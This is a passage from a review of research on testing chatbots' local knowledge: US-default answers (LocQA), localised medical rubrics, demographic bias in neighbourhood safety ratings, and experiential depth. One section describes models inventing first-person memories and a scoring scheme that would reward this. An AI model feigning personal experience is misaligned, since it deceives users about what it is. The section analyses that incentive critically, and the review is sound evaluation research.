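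Rules that change at a border can produce either error. A chatbot that gives Japan's ambulance number as 911 is wrong, because the number is 119. If it replies "911" to someone who hasn't named a country, the number is right for some countries but may be wrong where that person is. *INCLUDE-2.0* has a useful test for spotting such questions, which is whether people in several regions could ask the same thing and need different answers because their rules differ. Questions about speed limits, prescription rules and voting ages all meet this test.

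### Who is asking

In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health that a Mumbai charity built for women in an underserved community. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria by physicians. Myna Bolo answered 244 of 330 questions. Its automated scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly.

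One question was whether it is legal to breastfeed in public. Myna Bolo replied that Indian law doesn't forbid it, that people generally accept it and that a shawl gives some privacy. The rubric required a mention of American legal protections and of differences between countries. For a mother in Mumbai, Myna Bolo's answer is better than the one the rubric required. But a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same reply to an unknown user would make the mistake that Dey and colleagues object to, with India in place of the United States. So a tester needs to know whom the chatbot serves before scoring the reply.

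Another message read "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??". Myna Bolo answered as if 48 meant hours, but the rubric was based on 48 being the woman's age, when approaching menopause would be a likely explanation for the bleeding. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot's reading because its intended users have not reached menopause. Either reading could be wrong for a particular woman, and a short reply could have covered both.

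Local fit can also be used to excuse a weak answer. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and slept badly. The chatbot Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, and lost points for not mentioning antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that the drugs in the rubric are not available in India, at least without a prescription. Sertraline needs a prescription in the United States too, so this objection is hardly specific to India. Their stronger defence is that the designers wanted the chatbot to leave medication to doctors, but that has nothing to do with India.

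A question often reveals nothing about the person asking it. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether answers are safe by default for children, elderly people, people with a mental illness and people in financial difficulty. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed this check about 9% of the time on average.

### LocQA: which country a model assumes

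Most tests of cultural knowledge name the country in the question. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out to see which country a model assumes. Its benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, on topics such as the legal drinking age, the start of the fiscal year and the shape of a stop sign. The language is the only hint to the country, and often a weak one, since Spanish is used for 20 of the benchmark's countries.

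Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. They worded the questions so as not to reveal the country. The Hebrew version, for example, uses a general word for parliament instead of "Knesset". There are 49 pairs of language and country, and 44 × 49 gives the 2,156 questions in the paper's abstract. Each model receives only 528 different prompts (44 questions in 12 languages), because a Spanish speaker in Peru and one in Spain would ask each question in the same words.

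A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed which of the stored answers each response offered as correct. In a sample of 80 judgments, it agreed with people 92% of the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues then calculated the bias towards American answers in each language other than English:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of responses that include the American answer, and $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the average share of the language's countries that have the same answer as the United States. Subtracting $P_{\text{exp}}$ accounts for answers that match by coincidence. For example, LocQA gives the drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian is correct.

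Across 32 models, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The models also included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have all since been superseded. Apart from coincidences, the American answers fell into four groups.

| How the United States came in | Share of responses | Example |
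|---|---|---|
| Added to a correct local answer | 17.5% | A reply in Korean to a question about "my" dialling code listed the codes for Korea, the US and Japan |
| Preferred to other valid answers | 8.7% | A reply in Spanish gave the emergency number as 911, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain |
| Replaced the local answer | 6.5% | A reply in French gave the date of the US constitution |
| Used as a comparison | 1.4% | A reply about Spanish verbs compared them with English ones |

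The responses in the largest group may be acceptable. The reply about dialling codes began by saying that the answer depends on location, which is sensible when a Korean speaker might live in Seoul, Osaka or Los Angeles. The formula scores it the same as a bare "+1" because it checks only whether the American answer is present. Models use the United States as a second example suspiciously often, but 0.24 overstates how often a user would come away with the wrong country's rule. The 6.5% of responses that replaced the local answer, along with some of the 8.7%, give a better estimate.

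The same problem affects the result on instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They gave both versions three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2, so that the untuned ones would follow the format. Tuning increased the American bias in every model family, an effect they call a "Cultural Alignment Tax". Tuned models also gave more answers per question, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. A longer list has more chances to include the American answer, so the scoring probably accounts for some of the increase in bias, though it doesn't explain why the extra answer is so often American.

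For languages that several countries share, a second measure compares those countries with one another:

$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

The numerator is country $c$'s share of all matches between responses and stored answers, and the denominator is the share it would have if the models were not biased toward any country. A value above 1 means the country's answers appear too often. In Spanish, the values were high for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and low for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they were high for France and low for Haiti, Mali and Congo. A tenfold increase in a country's number of speakers was associated with an increase of about 0.19 in its score.

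Whether this is unfair depends on how countries are weighted. The measure gives Honduras as much weight as Mexico, which has more than ten times as many people. A chatbot that has to guess a user's country will be right more often if it guesses Mexico. But Hondurans would then get the wrong answer whenever the two countries' rules differ, even if the chatbot's average accuracy was high.

Models sometimes give the American answer even when the prompt removes the ambiguity by naming the country. When Mor-Lan and colleagues tested such prompts, the American answer made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes (a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and this share among models that were more than 70% accurate). These models did not necessarily give more American answers in total, since they made fewer mistakes and other kinds of error may have declined faster. The judge also had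 instructions to flag the American answer even when a response mentioned it only for comparison.

### When a model should ask which place

A chatbot could avoid guessing by asking which country the user is in, but LocQA has no separate category for such replies. The judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses, which include careful replies, refusals and irrelevant answers.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, distinguished answers that committed to one country's rules from more cautious ones. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses with the country whose rules it mainly used. With no added instructions, the American models answered English prompts with American rules 29% of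 the time, compared several countries 35% of the time and kept to general principles in nearly all the rest. The same models answered Mandarin prompts with Chinese rules 43% of the time and with American rules less than 1% of the time.

This seems to contradict LocQA, in which American answers appeared constantly in other languages, but the difference is mostly in how the two studies count answers. Wang and Suresh would label a list of dialling codes as a comparison of several countries, while LocQA would count it towards the American bias.

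The models could often avoid picking a country, but they stopped doing so when Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer. With that instruction, 74.5% of responses in English used American rules, and 53.3% of those in Chinese used Chinese rules. Telling the models to answer "directly and concisely" had little effect. Language is a poor basis for choosing a country, because a Mandarin speaker in Sedgewater who asks about sick pay needs the rules that apply there.

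Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when a question depends on local institutions and the user hasn't given one. If the model has to answer first, it should briefly outline how the rules differ or state at the start which country it is assuming. They also warn that frequent questions are tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which evaluates how models resolve ambiguous requests, includes instructions that would reduce this problem. The model should ask only about real ambiguities, all at once, and accept the user's reply without asking again. It should not silently choose the best-known interpretation.

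The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. If the likeliest place has probability $p$, an answer for the wrong place costs the user $L$, and a question costs $a$, then asking is better than guessing when

$$(1-p)L > a$$

If the model is 90% sure of the country, it should ask when a wrong answer would be more than ten times as bad as asking an extra question. A wrong tax deadline easily meets that condition, but a wrong telephone greeting probably doesn't. Emergencies are different because $a$ is also very high. Someone with chest pain should not have to say where they are first, so the best reply immediately gives the emergency numbers for several countries. LocQA would count that reply as biased if it included 911 alongside the correct local number.

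Models also make unstated assumptions when answering real users' questions. Ceron and colleagues took English queries from real chatbot conversations and checked whether the answers defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no sign of a country. About 9% did. Many of the queries, such as one about high-protein foods, hardly depend on the country, so the rate is probably higher among those that do. Web search did not lower the rate overall (9.1% without it, 13.1% with it). A search can find the rules for any country, but the query still doesn't show where the user lives.

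### Rubrics that score local adaptation

LocQA's questions have short answers. Advice usually doesn't, so testers score it with rubrics. HealthBench has a "global health" theme, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as testing whether a model can adapt advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases. Another theme tests whether the model asks for missing details. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, worth up to 10 points for good content and down to −10 for errors and risks. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

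$$s = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{maximum possible positive points}}$$

However, a rubric can also be unsuitable. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reviews all 5,000 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. Some criteria could require an American or Russian hotline number for a user with suicidal thoughts. Another rewards advising unsupervised use of a strong, prescription-only steroid for psoriasis, which is dangerous in Japan according to the review.

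In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of the benchmark for Japan. They started with a machine translation of 79 patient conversations and had GPT-5.5 draft local versions with citations to Japanese sources. A specialist physician then revised each case, and two other physicians reviewed it. The finished rubrics contain 1,022 criteria. In a case about cough syrup, if only the drug's name had been replaced, the rubric would have penalised a correct statement about the Japanese product, which has different ingredients. Reviewers also caught a draft that named a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

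Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the translated and the localised version. The table shows the results for seven of them. The last column covers only the 335 criteria that the team adapted to Japanese healthcare.

| Model | Translated version | Localised version | Japan-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.672 |
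| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 0.517 | 0.510 | 0.492 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.432 | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B (SFT) | 0.386 | 0.425 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.211 |

The last column is the best measure of local adaptation, because two thirds of the criteria behind the overall score test other things. Qwen3-Swallow is Qwen3 with further training on Japanese, which raised the Japan-specific score from 0.211 to 0.385 at this size. Etxaniz and colleagues found a similar gain on local questions after training a model on Basque.

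The individual verdicts suggest that translation is not good enough, although localisation changed the average score by only 0.027 and left most of the ranking intact. In 44 cases, the conversation was the same in both versions, so Hisada and colleagues could score identical answers under both rubrics. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 25.5% of the Japan-specific ones, compared with 7.3% when the judge scored an unchanged criterion again.

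One of these cases, from Brazil, concerned acute chest pain. The translated rubric awarded 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 answers did. Under the localised rubric, which required 119, 48 of the same answers earned the points. The overall score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, so a developer who looked only at total scores would not notice that the test was penalising correct advice.

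More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected were faults in the original rubrics unrelated to Japan, such as a deduction of 8 points for correct first aid. The test also covers only a small part of medicine, since it has just 79 conversations.

Testers can also write local rubrics from scratch. For OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects from food to law, each with weighted criteria and an ideal answer. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it may disadvantage OpenAI's models against other companies'. The questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. IndQA mainly tests knowledge of India, while JHealthBench-L comes closer to testing whether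 advice would work for a local patient.

### Safety ratings and neighbourhood names

Physicians can agree that 119 is the right number in Japan, but there is no agreed answer to whether a neighbourhood is safe at night. A model may base its advice on crime, on who lives there or on both. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tried to separate these influences. They asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 77 Chicago neighbourhoods and 109 in Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both. Nguyen and Lin averaged all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of using the single number it printed.

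Coordinates alone had little effect on most models' ratings. In Chicago, six of the seven models gave almost the same rating everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points or less. The exception was GPT-4o, whose ratings varied by 0.67 points. With names, the standard deviation ranged from 0.20 to 1.67 points across the seven models.

The names gave the models real information about the neighbourhoods. In Chicago, every model gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.80. The same was true in Los Angeles, except that the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to distinguish from chance. But for all seven models, adding the name also lowered ratings more in neighbourhoods with more Black residents in Chicago and more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

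A model that responded only to crime could produce the Chicago pattern without any stereotype. The share of Black residents and the violent crime rate correlate at 0.75 there, so either one accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other ($0.75^2 \approx 0.56$). Separating their effects requires neighbourhoods where the two diverge, such as mostly Black areas with little crime, and Chicago has few. Nguyen and Lin looked for pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but very different shares of Black residents and found only eight.

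In Los Angeles, crime and the share of Hispanic residents are much less closely linked, and the same method produced 28 pairs. Nguyen and Lin also estimated the effect across all the neighbourhoods in each city with a regression:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \,\text{crime} + \beta_2 \,\text{demographic share} + \beta_3 \log(\text{income})$$

Each predictor is measured in standard deviations, so $\beta_2$ is the change in rating when the group's share rises by one standard deviation, with crime and income held constant. A negative value means a penalty for a larger share.

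| Model | $\beta_2$, Chicago (95% interval) | $\beta_2$, Los Angeles (95% interval) | Gap in matched pairs, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.13) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 (−0.12 to +0.23) | −0.29 (−0.40 to −0.18) | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 (−0.17 to +0.23) | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.03) | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.69) | −0.62 (−0.87 to −0.37) | −1.24 |
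| GPT-4o-mini | +0.14 (−0.10 to +0.43) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.25) | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 (−0.54 to −0.07) | −0.49 (−0.67 to −0.31) | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.13 (−0.20 to +0.50) | −0.52 (−0.74 to −0.30) | −2.30 |

Every model shows a penalty in Los Angeles with both methods. If two neighbourhoods had the same crime rate and income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points less safe.

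For six of the seven models, the Chicago interval excludes a penalty beyond what crime explains as large as that model's estimate for Los Angeles. Nguyen and Lin treat Chicago as uninformative about such a penalty, but if the regression is sound, most of these models penalised Black neighbourhoods in Chicago less than Hispanic ones in Los Angeles, or not at all. This is only weak evidence, because with so few comparable neighbourhoods the regression relies heavily on its assumption that ratings fall in a straight line as crime rises.

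One objection is that recorded crime depends on where police patrol. Homicides are nearly always recorded, while offences such as trespassing are more likely to be recorded where officers look for them. In Los Angeles, homicide and trespassing rates are almost unrelated, and the models' ratings tended to be lower where homicide rates were higher. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the crime figures are a rough measure of the risk of walking at night, because they cover all hours and include violence between partners. Neighbourhoods with equal crime rates could still differ in street lighting or in how many people are about.

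Hiding neighbourhood names would not solve the problem. When six of the models were given only coordinates, the demographic gap in the matched pairs disappeared, but so did nearly all the variation that had tracked crime, which made their ratings almost useless. GPT-4o's ratings still varied without names, but some of its penalty remained (0.34 points in the matched pairs).

Adding facts didn't remove the penalty either. When Nguyen and Lin gave GPT-4o-mini each neighbourhood's crime-rate rank within its city, the link in Los Angeles between a name's effect and the neighbourhood's share of Hispanic residents did not weaken. They also moved names to the other city, asking for example about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles". The new ratings correlated with the originals at 0.89, which suggests that the ratings depended mainly on the name. However, the prompt allowed only a number,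 so the model couldn't answer that there was no such neighbourhood.

### Agreement with local reputation

These results are a warning that any localness metric that rewards a model for sharing residents' opinions can also reward it for learning their stereotypes. Nguyen and Lin cite earlier research in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore, where people perceived more crime in neighbourhoods with more young Black men, even after the researchers had accounted for measured crime.

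Suppose two Sedgewater streets have the same crime rate, but residents rate them 7 and 4 for safety at night because many distrust the migrant families on the second street. A chatbot that rates both streets 6 misses the residents' ratings by 1.5 points on average, while one that rates them 7 and 4 matches exactly. The more prejudiced chatbot would therefore score as more local. The incentive to reproduce prejudice may also grow as models improve, because in Nguyen and Lin's study the models that were better at telling a city's neighbourhoods apart tended to show the stronger demographic pattern. That trend is tentative because the study covered only seven models.

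Ignoring residents would also be a mistake, since they may know about dangers that never reach the police. A tester can ask for reasons and score those instead of the rating. A second person can check a claim like "the lamps on the towpath have been out since autumn", but not "it's a rough area". A chatbot can also report a street's reputation as a fact about the town, for example that some residents avoid the street after dark although its recorded crime is average. That answer shows more local knowledge than a rating of 4 out of 10. But the tester should still compare the chatbot's recommendations for matched streets, because GPT-4o-mini kept penalising neighbourhoods after receiving the crime figures.

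## Experiential depth: conveying what it is like to live in a place

An answer has experiential depth to the extent that it conveys what residents feel about a place, what they remember, what they do together and why these things matter to them. If a chatbot tells a newcomer that some residents avoid a street after dark, the fact is useful but conveys little of what it is like to live there. Friends may make excuses not to visit, and neighbours may look out for one another more because of the street's dangers.

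Records about a place often leave out what it is like to live there. When Gao and colleagues asked people what being local meant, one person's answer included "remembering things about the place that are no longer there". A good business directory, for example, would delete a bakery called Hartley's when it shut. A language model shouldn't send a newcomer there for bread, but telling them that people still give directions by "the old Hartley's corner" would help them follow a conversation.

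### Warm, vivid and deep

Readers can easily mistake friendly or colourful writing for experiential depth. The table tests the definition on pairs of invented answers about Sedgewater. Everything in the right-hand column is assumed to have come from residents.

| Mistaken for depth | Shallower answer | Deeper answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Sedgewater is a friendly town where everyone feels at home. | Several newcomers said it took a winter of queuing for bread before anyone talked to them. |
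| Positive sentiment | Residents adore the regatta. | Rowing families plan their summer around the regatta, and people near the river dread the parking. |
| Vivid style | Silver mist drifts over the sleeping river at dawn. | In February, people on Mill Lane check the river level before they go to bed. |
| Personal voice | I'll never forget my father carrying me through the flood. | One man told the history society that his father had carried him through the flood. |

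Sentiment-scoring software would rate the shallower answer higher in the first two rows. The mist may be real, but a visitor could see it from a hotel window. Checking the river level is dull, but the newcomer learns from it what people on Mill Lane worry about.

An answer can have both style and depth, since a good writer could describe the river gauge beautifully. One way to separate them is to rewrite each answer in flat language and score the result. The description of the mist becomes "there is sometimes mist on the river", while the line about the river level loses almost nothing.

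Answers that describe what it is like to live in a place also have to be true. If a model says that people on Mill Lane check the river and nobody there does, it has fabricated a detail that is more persuasive than a wrong opening time. The tester can't verify such a detail on a map, so they have to ask residents or find what residents have written about it.

### Feigned experience

Both answers about the flood describe the same event, but the first-person one is false because a language model has no father and has never been in a flood. The localness game rewarded such claims, but a measure of useful answers must not reward them.

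Deducting a few points when a model invents personal experience may not be enough. If an invented childhood memory earned three points for emotional detail and lost one for dishonesty, training a model on the score would produce more invented memories. A tester could instead check for invented experience before scoring anything else, and fail any answer that contains it. The rule should allow quotations from residents and fiction that the user has asked for.

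*Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (Hao, 2026) shows how convincing feigned experience can be. Hao simulated a week in the lives of 11 residents of a Shenzhen neighbourhood. A language model planned each household's trips using map data, and software checked that the plans were feasible and worked out the routes. The model then answered questions in the first person as each of the nine adults. One simulated parent described taking a feverish child to hospital, "squeezing onto a bus with the child in their arms". The trip records have fields for route, time and companions, but none for how crowded a bus was.

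Some of the complaints came from errors in the map data. An elderly agent called Aunt Chen objected to a 24-minute trip for groceries, but the shop was a bakery listed as a grocer. Two agents wanted parcel collection points closer to home, but Hao points out that most residential areas in China already have them and that the map didn't show them.

The agents' ratings also had little to do with how long their trips took. Qiang Wu, whose trips averaged 30.7 minutes, gave travel 7 out of 10, where 10 meant no burden. Mr. Gao, who has trouble walking, gave it 4, although his trips averaged 22.6 minutes. Across the nine adults, the correlation between average travel time and rating is only −0.16, calculated from Hao's tables. A shorter walk could well be harder for Mr. Gao, but a model generated his rating, and no real man in Shenzhen who has trouble walking was asked for one.

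Hao warns that the ratings are not survey observations and should not replace a survey of residents. The system links every answer to the trips behind it, which makes errors like the one about the bakery easier to find. For experiential depth, though, these links are only useful if the evidence comes from someone who experienced what the answer describes.

### What place-attachment questionnaires measure

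Psychologists and geographers have long used questionnaires to measure people's bonds with places. Place-attachment and sense-of-place scales typically list statements such as "I feel at home here" or "I would miss this town if I moved away". People rate how strongly they agree with each statement, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Some statements concern identity, or how much the place is part of who someone is, and others concern dependence, or how well the place suits what someone wants to do compared with other places. Locals scored higher on average than nonlocals on the scale used in the localness game, which is some evidence that the scale measures what it should.

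These questionnaires don't transfer directly to texts because they ask about the respondent's own feelings. A chatbot that agreed with "I feel at home here" would be feigning experience again. A human rater could instead answer the questions by judging how attached the writer seems to the place, but tourist-board brochures would then score very highly.

A high attachment score also means something different for a person and for an answer. A person with a high score has a strong bond with a place, but an answer can convey residents' experience very well by reporting that their bonds are weak, for instance that most teenagers in Sedgewater can't wait to leave. Fear and resentment are also part of living somewhere, and an answer that mentioned them would score lower on a scale where more attachment is always better.

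The questionnaires are more useful as a source of reference data. If 60% of a sample of residents said they would miss Sedgewater and 25% said they would not, an answer claiming that everyone loves the town would be wrong. The scores measure how attached residents are but not what they are attached to, so the tester would also need to ask them what they would miss.

### LocalBench's questions about emotional connection

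LocalBench has 838 questions labelled "emotional connection", or 5.7% of the benchmark. In the definitions of localness that people wrote for the framework behind it, emotional themes made up 32% of all mentions. The small number of questions is less of a problem than their content, because 720 of the 838 come from census-type data. Gao and colleagues asked about four indicators in each of 180 counties:

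- the number of residents who reported "American" ancestry
- the percentage who were Hispanic or Latino
- an index of ethnic and linguistic variety
- the percentage with none of the official components of social vulnerability

None of these is a feeling. The number of people reporting American ancestry depends heavily on how many people live in the county. An index of variety (a fractionalization index) usually gives the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups:

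$$F = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population. A county split evenly between two groups scores 0.5 whether or not the groups mix. Such figures may be related to belonging, but Gao and colleagues offer no evidence that a model that can recall them can also accurately describe how residents feel.

The other 118 questions, 54 from Reddit and 64 from local news, make up 0.8% of the benchmark. LocalBench's rules against opinions also excluded most of what experiential depth covers, and the instructions specifically ruled out "Questions asking how people felt". Writers of a factual quiz need such rules, but a question about a feeling can't be made objective without changing what it asks about. Gao and colleagues report that questions rejected as subjective were among the hardest to repair and often needed a complete rethink.

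The instructions allowed questions about shared experience only if several people in a thread or article had expressed the same view and the consensus was unambiguous. The stored answer could then summarize that view. If Sedgewater residents in a thread were evenly split over a new cycle lane, the thread could be used for a question about the date the lane opened, but not about what residents thought of it.

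The stored answers to the emotional questions average 3 tokens (words or pieces of words), the shortest of any dimension, so a model could get full marks for emotional connection without describing an emotion.

### Thick evaluation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) bases its alternative to such tests on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed. A thick description explains what the wink meant to the people involved, who may have been flirting, conspiring or making fun of someone else's wink. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of how AI represents cultures are thin, because they check visible features against a reference or have people with no experience of the culture rate outputs on narrow scales.

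The researchers held workshops with 37 people, 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Before the workshops, participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated images from the prompts, and each participant commented on their own set alone. The groups then met for about four hours to discuss what a good representation would be and try to improve the prompts. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. From the transcripts and comments, they identified five qualities that participants looked for. The last column of the table lists how each might apply to text.

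| Quality | Example from the workshops | Possible equivalent in an answer about Sedgewater |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong shape | The footbridge is in the wrong place |
| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka never showed beaches | A description of daily life never mentions the river |
| Specificity | A sari looked typical of a different region | A custom belongs to the whole county |
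| Coherence | People were boating at a Sikh temple | Families picnic on the towpath in February |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man had a beard | Every resident is a quaint old boatman |

Three of these qualities overlap with measures of specificity and appropriateness, but missingness and connotation go beyond them. Scorers usually check what an answer contains, so they can easily overlook the omission of something any resident would have mentioned. They can also approve every sentence in an answer that leaves a false impression, because each detail, such as Sedgewater's old boatman, may be true.

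A picture of a person has to show some kind of clothing, whereas a text can leave clothing out without anyone noticing. A text can also describe the different ways women dress. For images, one Pakistani participant suggested that one picture in a set of four show a woman from a more modern part of society.

Participants couldn't always explain their judgments, and several used phrases like "there's a vibe", so a written rubric would miss some of what they noticed. They also disagreed about what a good image should show. In the Pakistan workshop, some wanted more Western clothes and modern scenes to counter the stereotype of a backward country, while others wanted to keep the traditional dress, stray cats and electricity poles. Neither side was factually wrong, so a better reference image would not have resolved the disagreement.

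Discussion sometimes filled gaps in participants' knowledge. One described egg-breaking contests at the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, and another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Qadri and colleagues see such exchanges as a strength of the method. But people who have talked for four hours no longer give independent opinions, and a confident speaker may have swayed the rest. A tester can get both independent opinions and the benefit of discussion by recording each person's judgment before and after it.

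The case for thick evaluation still rests mostly on argument. Qadri and colleagues did not compare thick and thin methods on the same outputs to see which better predicted what other members of the community would think. They do not claim that the five qualities apply outside the three countries, and they leave open how the method should change for text. They also acknowledge that the method is slow and hard to scale. It seems best suited to identifying what a quicker test should look for, such as the ten things that almost every resident of a town would mention.

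### Residents' stories from Atlanta

*Collective Narrative Grounding* gathered stories from Atlanta residents at three mapping workshops. Gao and colleagues projected a satellite image onto a table covered with paper, and the 24 participants, aged 18 to 55, traced the map and marked places that mattered to them. Facilitators treated the residents as the experts and began with their favourite spots rather than the area's problems. A facilitator might ask someone to describe their last visit to an area instead of asking what public transport was like.

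This produced details that a direct question would probably have missed. One participant had walked home from a rainy festival for almost an hour in muddy boots, along roads without proper sidewalks. A city report might record the same problem as incomplete sidewalk coverage. Another participant said people were shocked to hear of a university downtown and believed nobody could go there after 8 p.m. The participant thought the area was "really not that bad", so the story contains two views of the same place.

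Gao and colleagues propose turning the stories into a database that a chatbot can search. Software and people would divide the transcripts into separate stories and extract the places, times and factual claims. Residents would then check the results and could mark a story as disputed. The database would keep each story's full wording next to the extracted claims. This matters because a claim such as "people avoid downtown after 8 p.m." omits that the person who reported it disagreed with it.

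A resident and a researcher rated GPT-5's answers to the 20 workshop questions and found only four fully correct. Their published labels account for only 19 answers, and their 84.2% agreement matches 16 out of 19, so they probably rated only 19. However, the paper's summary gives the share of correct answers as "fewer than 21%", which fits four out of 20 (20%) but not four out of 19 (21.05%).

Whichever total is right, the test was about facts. Most of the questions Gao and colleagues use to illustrate the problem are also factual, such as who runs the food pantry in a church basement.

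The paper predicts that residents' stories would help, because they contained the missing facts for most of the answers that were not fully correct. It doesn't test this by giving GPT-5 the stories and asking the questions again. That would be an easy test, since the questions came from the same workshops as the stories, and a higher score would mainly show that the model could find an answer in text it was given.

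Testing experiential depth would require different questions, such as what it is like to get home from a festival in the park. The tester could collect answers written with and without the stories, and show both to residents who had not attended the workshops. If those residents recognised more of their own lives in the answers written with the stories, the stories would have added more than the missing facts.

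### Why one convincing voice is not enough

The muddy walk was one person's experience, and someone who drove home would describe that night differently. An answer that conveys one resident's view well can be true and moving but still mislead readers about the town. Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models are more likely to mislead in this way, because their accounts of places and residents vary less than people's do.

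Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Each model described every scene once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The neutral descriptions were closest in meaning to those written from a European and North American viewpoint. The researchers then compared the models with people, using 1,000 photographs from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a public archive in which contributors describe their pictures. They measured variety by converting each description into an embedding $e_i$ and calculating its average distance from the centre of the group, $\bar{e}$:

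$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,\bar{e})\bigr)$$

A higher value means that the $N$ descriptions differ more in meaning. The table also shows how many of the two-word sequences in the texts were distinct and how positive the texts were, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre | 0.734 | 0.391 to 0.418 |
| Share of distinct two-word sequences | 0.686 | 0.337 to 0.392 |
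| Sentiment | 0.387 | 0.823 to 0.975 |

Asking the models to take a British viewpoint brought their descriptions only slightly closer to the human ones. The average distance fell by between 0.005 and 0.016, to about 0.52. Zhao and colleagues warn of "proxy perception", in which a model's output seems locally sensitive but hides the variety of people it appears to represent.

Part of the gap was inevitable because many people wrote the human descriptions and could mention whatever they liked, while each model wrote all 1,000 of its descriptions and had to keep to what was visible. Geograph contributors also do not have to live near the places they photograph. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the models' descriptions are uniform and cheerful, but weaker evidence about residents' experience.

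Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced known differences between groups in how people rate street scenes, by gender, age and country. In 81.7% of comparisons, the model made the same choice for every group. It reproduced the human pattern in 2.2% and reversed it in another 2.2%, and the rest were mixed. Zhao and colleagues don't explain in their published methods how they gave the models each group's identity, so it is hard to tell how much the prompts affected these results.

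*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly examines disagreement among residents. In a survey, 843 Americans rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale, once for a project two miles from home and once for a project an eighth of a mile away. Support was lower for the closer project, and the drop was larger among homeowners than among renters. Eight open models answered the same questions in about 720 sessions each, prompted with a person's political affiliation and whether they rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

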